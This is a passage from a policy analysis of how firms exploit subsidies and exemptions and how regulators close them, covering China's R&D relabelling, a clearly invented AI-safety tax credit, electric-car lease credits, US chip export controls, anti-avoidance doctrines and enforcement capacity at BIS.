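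That 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, and relabelling makes up a larger share of the increase. Suppose a large firm reports R&D of exactly 3% of sales and 24.2% of that is relabelled, so its real R&D is 2.27% of sales. In the model, the median firm that joined raised its real R&D by 16.4%. If this firm did the same, it would have spent 1.95% of sales without the tax cut. Relabelling would then account for 0.73 of the 1.05 percentage points by which its reported R&D rose, or about 69%. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median.

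The estimates also depend on how one interprets the drop in administrative expenses. Some firms may have identified genuine research that they had previously recorded as administration. The researchers tested this by assuming that a quarter of the drop came from such corrections, and their other results barely changed.

The programme may still have been worthwhile despite the relabelling. Chen and colleagues estimate that it reduced welfare if benefits to other firms are ignored, but research often produces knowledge that others can use. The programme breaks even if doubling average R&D across the economy makes firms 6.9% more productive through such spillovers, and the researchers note that other studies often find larger effects. Similarly, if most of the benefit of AI safety work goes to people other than the developer, a government might accept a fair amount of relabelling to get more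 of the real work.

### An invented safety credit

The rest of this analysis is inference, and the credit it describes, including the figures, is invented. Suppose a government refunds 25% of what an AI developer spends on safety work done by its own staff on its own computers. The credit excludes contractors, rented computing power and affiliates, because officials want to check only one company's accounts.

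Before the credit, one developer spends $80 million a year on safety, half of which would qualify. The half that would not qualify is $16 million for rented computing power, $16 million for outside testers and $8 million for work at an affiliate.

The developer first claims for the $40 million of qualifying work it had already planned. It receives $10 million and, like most recipients of the electric-car credits, does not change its behaviour.

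The developer then transfers the affiliate's researchers to its own payroll and buys computers to replace the rented ones, which adds $24 million to its claim and earns it another $6 million a year. By the switching condition in Section 1, it will do this if the move costs less than $6 million a year. It could also replace its outside testers with employees and collect $4 million more. We assume that it keeps them because its customers trust independent tests. A developer with less demanding customers might replace them, and the credit would then have paid it to do its own testing.

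New projects qualify too, but the credit favours those with the lowest cost to the developer after commercial returns. Suppose two projects each cost $8 million and qualify for a $2 million credit. The first makes a model more reliable at refusing dangerous requests, which would also bring in $6.5 million from business customers. The second studies whether models hide their aims from their developers, which may matter more to the public but is worth only $1 million to the company. The credit turns a $1.5 million loss on the first project into a $0.5 million gain, but still leaves a $5 million loss on the second. The developer therefore chooses the first, which it was already close to doing.

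Finally, the developer relabels ordinary work. For example, engineers who fix crashes could record their hours as reliability research. The genuine part of the claim is now $72 million. If relabelled work makes up the same share of the total as in the Chinese study, the developer claims $95 million, including $23 million for relabelled work.

| Part of the claim | Amount, $ million | Credit, $ million | New safety work, $ million |
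|---|---|---|---|
| Work already planned | 40 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Work moved from elsewhere | 24 | 6.00 | 0 |
| New project | 8 | 2.00 | 8 |
| Relabelled work | 23 | 5.75 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 23.75 | 8 |

In official figures, qualifying safety spending would have more than doubled, from $40 million to $95 million. Total safety work, including the kinds that do not qualify, would have risen by 10%, from $80 million to $88 million. The government would have paid about $3 for each extra dollar of safety work.

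The Chinese share may not carry over to AI developers. They could find it easier to relabel other work as safety than as research, because the same training often makes a model both more useful and less likely to comply with dangerous requests. The form of the benefit also matters. Chen and colleagues argue that a credit open to every firm spreads auditors thinly, whereas a threshold lets them concentrate on the firms that claim to have crossed it. But few companies train the largest models, so a government could examine each company closely. It is unclear which of these effects would be larger.

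### Limiting the waste

Supporters of a safety credit could reply that a government could avoid much of this waste by basing the credit on outcomes rather than on spending. For example, it could reward a developer if independent experts need longer than before to break a model's safeguards. The developer would then gain nothing by relabelling expenses or moving staff. The Ohio bill moves towards this approach by requiring verification organisations to propose measurable outcomes, with baselines and targets.

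Outcome tests have other drawbacks. Somebody has to design them, keep them secret and repeat them for each new model. A developer can also train its model to do well on a known test without making it safer in general. The worst accidents are too rare to measure, and early research may have no measurable result for years. A payment based only on outcomes would leave out the study of hidden aims, as the credit did.

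Audits can reduce relabelling, and they make the most sense for large claims. If an audit costs $1 million and finds half of the relabelled work in the example, it saves the government about $2.9 million. For a start-up that claims $400,000 and relabels the same share, the audit would save only about $12,000. Auditing a random few of the small claims and imposing heavy penalties would be cheaper.

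The Chinese programme also suggests that audits have limits. Every firm that applied to InnoCom had to undergo one, and national ministries and the tax bureau took over certification from local officials in 2008. About a quarter of the reported R&D was still relabelled spending, although the share might have been higher without the checks. Applying cost large firms that joined an average of 4.4% of expected profit, and such costs help explain why so many firms stayed out, probably including some that did real research. An auditor can check whether work concerned safety, but usually cannot tell whether the developer would have done it without the credit.

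A smaller payment makes all four responses less attractive. In one simulation with an R&D threshold of 6%, Chen and colleagues make the benefit much smaller by raising the special tax rate from 10% to 21%. The relabelled share falls by almost ten percentage points, but firms also do less real research.

If the invented developer's credit were 10%, its planned work would cost the government $4 million instead of $10 million, and moving staff and computers might no longer be worth the trouble. But the credit on the new project would be only $0.8 million, too little to cover the project's $1.5 million loss, so the developer would drop it. The government would then spend at least $4 million for no extra safety work.

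A grant for a particular project might do better. The study of hidden aims costs $8 million and is worth $1 million to the developer, so a grant of a little over $7 million would get it done. That is less than a third of what the 25% credit cost, for the same amount of new work. The government would have to choose projects well, though, and applicants would still have a reason to propose research they had already planned.

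## How regulators close exemptions, and at what cost

A government can try to limit waste when it designs a new grant or credit, but closing an exemption is harder once companies have built a business around it. Every method of closing one requires information officials may not have, and most methods also burden people who were not avoiding the rules.

### Treating equivalent deals alike

The most direct remedy is to remove the difference in treatment. If a state taxed groceries and restaurant meals at the same rate, a supermarket would gain nothing by selling prepared meals as groceries. Officials would not have to investigate motives, because the tax would be the same either way. They would still have to know which deals are close substitutes, and they can only guess at substitutes that don't exist yet.

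Regulators also have to decide whether to apply the stricter or the looser treatment to both forms of a transaction. Congress could have ended the incentive to lease electric cars by applying the origin tests to leases or by dropping them for purchases. Denying a benefit to both forms hurts people with a good reason to use the exempt one, such as drivers who owed too little tax to use the buyers' credit. Granting it to both costs more and may defeat the rule's purpose. Often a change only moves the boundary between what is covered and what is exempt. The remote-access rule treated foreign rentals more like chip sales, but it created a new difference between foreign data centres and American ones.

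### Looking through and adding up

Under a look-through rule, officials consider who ultimately owns, uses or benefits from the goods, regardless of who signed the contract. The rule works against a shell company only if someone can trace who is behind it. Checking another layer can expose a hidden owner, but it also adds another chance of error. Suppose a chip supplier has to find out who rents from a data centre, who owns that customer, and whether the customer is working for somebody else. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

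Under its remote-access rule, BIS counts a data centre's failure to answer against the chip supplier. This saves officials work and gives data centres a reason to keep records. It also shuts out honest customers in countries where nobody records who owns a private company.

An aggregation rule adds related purchases or sites together before applying a threshold, so officials need a complete list of them. A government register can provide that list only if every seller reports to it and uses the same identifier for each customer. Officials also need ownership records to know which customers are related, so an aggregation rule has all the weaknesses of the look-through test it relies on.

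It also reaches only as far as the drafters chose. National Law Review points out that the remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy each year without a licence. But a customer that rented slightly under 12 million TPP from each of three unconnected data centres would have nearly 36 million, about a third more than the Diffusion Rule's allowance.

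### Notices and reports

BIS can also tell an individual company that a particular item or destination now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Under the remote-access rule, it can do so when it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will serve restricted customers, according to National Law Review. A notice works quickly and can stop a deal that a general rule would miss. But officials need specific intelligence about the deal, and the notice binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can take over the sale until it gets a notice too. Since BIS does not normally publish these notices, other companies cannot learn from them where the limits are.

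A reporting duty helps officials decide which of the other tools they need, though it doesn't block any deals itself. It works only if the reports also cover deals below the threshold, where bunching would appear. Companies that are breaking the law probably won't report it, so the reports mostly reveal lawful avoidance. They are still useful, because most of the conduct described so far was lawful or arguably lawful. The main risk is that officials won't have time to read the reports.

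### Reinterpretation and repeal

An agency can close a gap in a day by reinterpreting an old rule, as long as the new reading is plausible. BIS offered two such readings in 2026, one for Chinese-owned subsidiaries and one for rented chips. This approach harms those who relied on the earlier reading, because they now learn that they may have broken the law. WilmerHale describes BIS's old advice on computing services as "widely cited". If an agency can reverse such advice for past deals, companies will trust its next opinion less, and some will turn down lawful business to be safe. A court could also reject the new reading, which would leave the gap open and better known.

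Officials need almost no information to repeal a whole programme, because they do not have to tell good deals from bad ones. For the same reason, repeal also ends whatever the programme did well. When Congress ended both electric-car credits, it stopped subsidising both leased imports and cars that met every origin test.

Repealing a restriction can also remove permissions. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it removed the exception for small orders and a scheme for authorising trusted data centres along with the worldwide licence requirement, according to Holland & Knight. BIS had stopped enforcing the rule 18 months before it had a replacement, which National Law Review describes as discarding a struggling but functional rule too early.

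### General anti-avoidance standards

A court or agency can also refuse to honour a deal that satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. US tax law has used this idea since the 1930s. Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of her company without paying tax on a dividend, so she created a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within days. The appeals court accepted that she was free to arrange her affairs to save tax, and added that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", in a passage reproduced in *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023). The Supreme Court still ruled against her, because what she had done, apart from the tax motive, was not "the thing which the statute intended".

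Congress wrote a related test, the economic substance doctrine, into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a deal passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than that tax effect. To apply the test, officials need evidence of the deal's real risks and the reasons for it, which usually means reading contracts and internal emails years later.

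Judges disagree about how far to take such doctrines. In 2017 a federal appeals court let Summa Holdings, a family company, use an export tax break to move money into the family's tax-free retirement accounts, because the company had followed the wording of both provisions.

Economists and tax scholars disagree about whether the doctrines help. Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, argues that they make the tax system more efficient by reducing how much taxable income shrinks when taxes rise. But the doctrines cannot identify avoidance perfectly, so taxpayers also respond to them in wasteful ways. For example, the purchase options in the subway-car deals were written to look good in court.

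The invented example in Section 1, where each party that switched gained 25, shows how large this waste can be. Suppose a new doctrine forces every switcher to spend an extra 10 on features that make the deal look genuine.

| Original switching costs | Extra cost from the doctrine | Share that switches | Paid out per 100 parties | Used up in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | None | 62.5% | 1,562.5 | 781.25 |
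| 0 to 40 | 10 | 37.5% | 937.5 | 656.25 |
| 0 to 4 | None | 100% | 2,500 | 200 |
| 0 to 4 | 10 | 100% | 2,500 | 1,200 |

The doctrine reduces the government's bill by 40% and waste by 16% when switching is already fairly expensive. When switching is cheap, the doctrine deters nobody and increases waste sixfold, and it would start to deter people only once the extra cost passed 21. A weak doctrine can therefore be worse than none, particularly against deals that companies can copy from a template.

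O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, goes further, writing that the economic substance doctrine "has no basis in economics". Courts often ask whether a deal would have made a profit before tax, but he argues that a deal that is profitable only after tax isn't necessarily a waste of resources. Any subsidy for an unprofitable project, such as an early solar farm, is meant to produce such deals. Unlike Weisbach, O'Reilly doubts that denying the tax benefit reduces the economic damage taxes do.

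His objection is convincing against a test of pre-tax profit, but less so against the question in Gregory's case, which depends on the statute's purpose. That question is also easier to apply to export controls, where an official could ask whether a deal gives a restricted company the computing power that the rule was meant to deny it.

### Precise rules or broad standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a limit of 10²⁶ operations, before people act. Officials or judges decide much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, when they apply it afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because everyone they cover has to work out what they mean.

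Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each deal, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of deals *n* satisfies

*n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*)

In a hypothetical example, the rule costs $10 million to write and $2,000 per deal, while the standard costs $1 million to write and $20,000 per deal. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 500 deals.

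For 1,000 deals, the rule in the example costs $12 million and the standard costs $21 million, but these figures don't account for companies redesigning deals to get around the rule. If companies redesign 100 of the deals, and the standard would have stopped all 100, the standard is worth the extra $9 million once each of those deals does more than $90,000 of harm.

The best argument for precise rules is that people can obey them. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Companies that cannot tell which deals are lawful will abandon some lawful ones, especially under export rules that penalise honest mistakes. Vague wording also lets officials favour companies they like.

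The best argument for standards is that companies can easily plan around precise rules, since they need to find only one substitute that the drafters didn't foresee. The companies that sell AI chips or train the largest models are also few, rich and well advised, so they can bear more uncertainty than a family leasing a car.

Companies can also behave strategically under standards, because they know their compliance costs better than officials do. If officials decide what is reasonable by looking at what companies already do, each company has a reason to do little and claim that doing more would be ruinous.

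Precise rules suit car leases because there were hundreds of thousands of them each year. Standards are better suited to very large chip orders, which are few and could each do serious harm. An agency can also combine the two by setting a precise limit and asking to see borderline cases before they go ahead, as BIS did in October 2023 with a "gray zone". Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that chips below the new density limit could require prior notification if they would "contravene the original intention of the rule". The exporter then gets an answer before it ships instead of years later in court.

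But BIS defined the edges of the grey zone with numbers, so the backstop became another threshold that a chip could fall just below. For a chip of the H20's density, the zone began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has a TPP of about 2,370.

### How long the responses took

| Exemption | Start | Response | Months | Another defensible count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased electric cars | January 2023, lease credit begins | September 2025, both credits end | 33 | 37, from the passage of the law in August 2022 |
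| Chips designed under the 2022 limits | October 2022, first limits | October 2023, new limits | 12 | 13, to the date the new limits took effect |
| Sales to foreign subsidiaries | May 2025, BIS drops the Diffusion Rule | May 2026, BIS guidance | 12 | 0, if the requirement never lapsed |
| Remote access | October 2022, first limits | November 2026, new rule | 49 | 214, from the advisory opinion of January 2009 |

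The choice of dates matters most for remote access. Counting from October 2022 assumes that rental became a problem when the United States first restricted chip sales. BIS did not publicly ask for advice on rental until a year later, and counting from that request makes the delay 37 months. If rental has been illegal since 2023, as BIS now maintains, then BIS wrote the remedy within a year but failed to explain it for another three years.

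The end dates are also debatable. Congress ended the lease credit as part of a broad cut in clean-energy subsidies, so that date doesn't really mark the closing of an exemption. The 2023 chip limits were a quick response, but Nvidia soon had a new chip that complied with them.

Four cases are too few to establish that agencies respond fastest when they clearly have the authority to act, as BIS did when it tightened its chip limits and issued guidance without help from Congress. Even if the order were random, any given pair of cases would be the two fastest one time in six. Three of the cases involve the same agency, so they are not independent. The table also includes only exemptions that ended. The Gas Guzzler Tax has exempted light trucks for more than 40 years, and adding cases like that would make the typical response look much slower.

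### What delays a response

People who benefit from an exemption usually have more reason to lobby than those who pay for it. The lease credit was worth about $250 million a year to foreign carmakers but cost about $12 per US household, so few taxpayers had a reason to organise. Resistance to closing an exemption also tends to grow with time. An operator that has built a data centre in Malaysia for Chinese customers has far more to lose than one that is still considering building there. Nobody has measured how much lobbying delayed any of the four responses.

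When its authority to close an exemption is in doubt, an agency may wait for the legislature to act, as BIS seems to have done while the Remote Access Security Act was stalled in the Senate. Disagreement among officials can add to the delay.

A government can suspend a finished rule as part of a trade deal, as the United States did with the Affiliates Rule. The concession may have been worthwhile, since American manufacturers need China's rare earths. But it makes an anti-avoidance rule something to bargain with, and exporters have to follow trade talks to know whether they must check who owns their customers.

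Staff shortages affect every tool that relies on checking. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that funded positions at BIS rose 45% between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, from 403 to 585, while its funding roughly doubled. Most of the new positions did not go to export controls on chips. BIS used its largest recent increases to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office that protects technology supply chains within the United States.

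Export Administration, the division that handles licences, gained one position in that period, for a total of 218, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Export Enforcement gained 76, for a total of 247. Together, the two divisions account for only 77 of the 182 new positions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The money would have paid for 226 new enforcement positions, more than doubled the number of officers who monitor exports abroad, and added specialist engineers who could judge borderline chips. Congress provided $235 million. BIS requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which would nearly double its budget, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

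Funding new positions helps only if BIS can fill them and keep the staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% and a fall of about 25% in licences processed, with billions of dollars of exports waiting. The remote-access rule adds applications to that queue, some with a 90-day deadline.

Inspections are also behind, and a look-through rule has little effect if officials rarely check where goods are. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had carried out post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong on time. These verifications check that goods are where the exporter said they would be. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that BIS was not doing them consistently.

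Some of the problems have more to do with management than money. GAO found that BIS last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. It also found that BIS did not give the other departments that review licences ready access to all the relevant information, and sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. The Commerce Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, but in December 2025 it said it did not plan to respond to them further. In May 2026 it had no progress to report on a workforce plan.

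Regulators can also use a new rule to avoid fixing enforcement. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS did not publish its evidence for each of the five countries that now need licences, or estimate how much diversion the licences would stop compared with better enforcement of existing controls. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know whether additional money should go to drafting rules or inspecting data centres.

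### Exemptions that an agency keeps on purpose

Closing an exemption can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a licence application costs $5,000 in company and official time, and one small chip rental in 1,000 would cause harm. Requiring a licence for all 1,000 costs $5 million, so it is worthwhile only if the review would catch the harmful rental and the harm would exceed $5 million. The harm must be greater still when staff are scarce, because officials reviewing small rentals have less time to review large ones.

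An agency may also want to protect harmless uses, as BIS did with recommender systems, or keep a lawful route open because it is easier to watch than an illegal one. And it may want to give people time to adjust. Under the remote-access rule, shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale.

Outsiders often cannot tell a deliberate exemption from an oversight or a favour. An agency can help by stating its reason for the exemption, collecting data on who uses it, and setting an end date. But agencies can easily move end dates. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rules for chip factories, certain advanced chips are presumed to need a licence, but a factory can overcome the presumption if, for example, the chip's designer meets set criteria. The conditions for doing so included a deadline of 13 April 2026.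 BIS replaced it with a later one in a rule scheduled for publication four days before the original deadline (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The extra time may have been justified, but companies that expect another extension have less reason to prepare.
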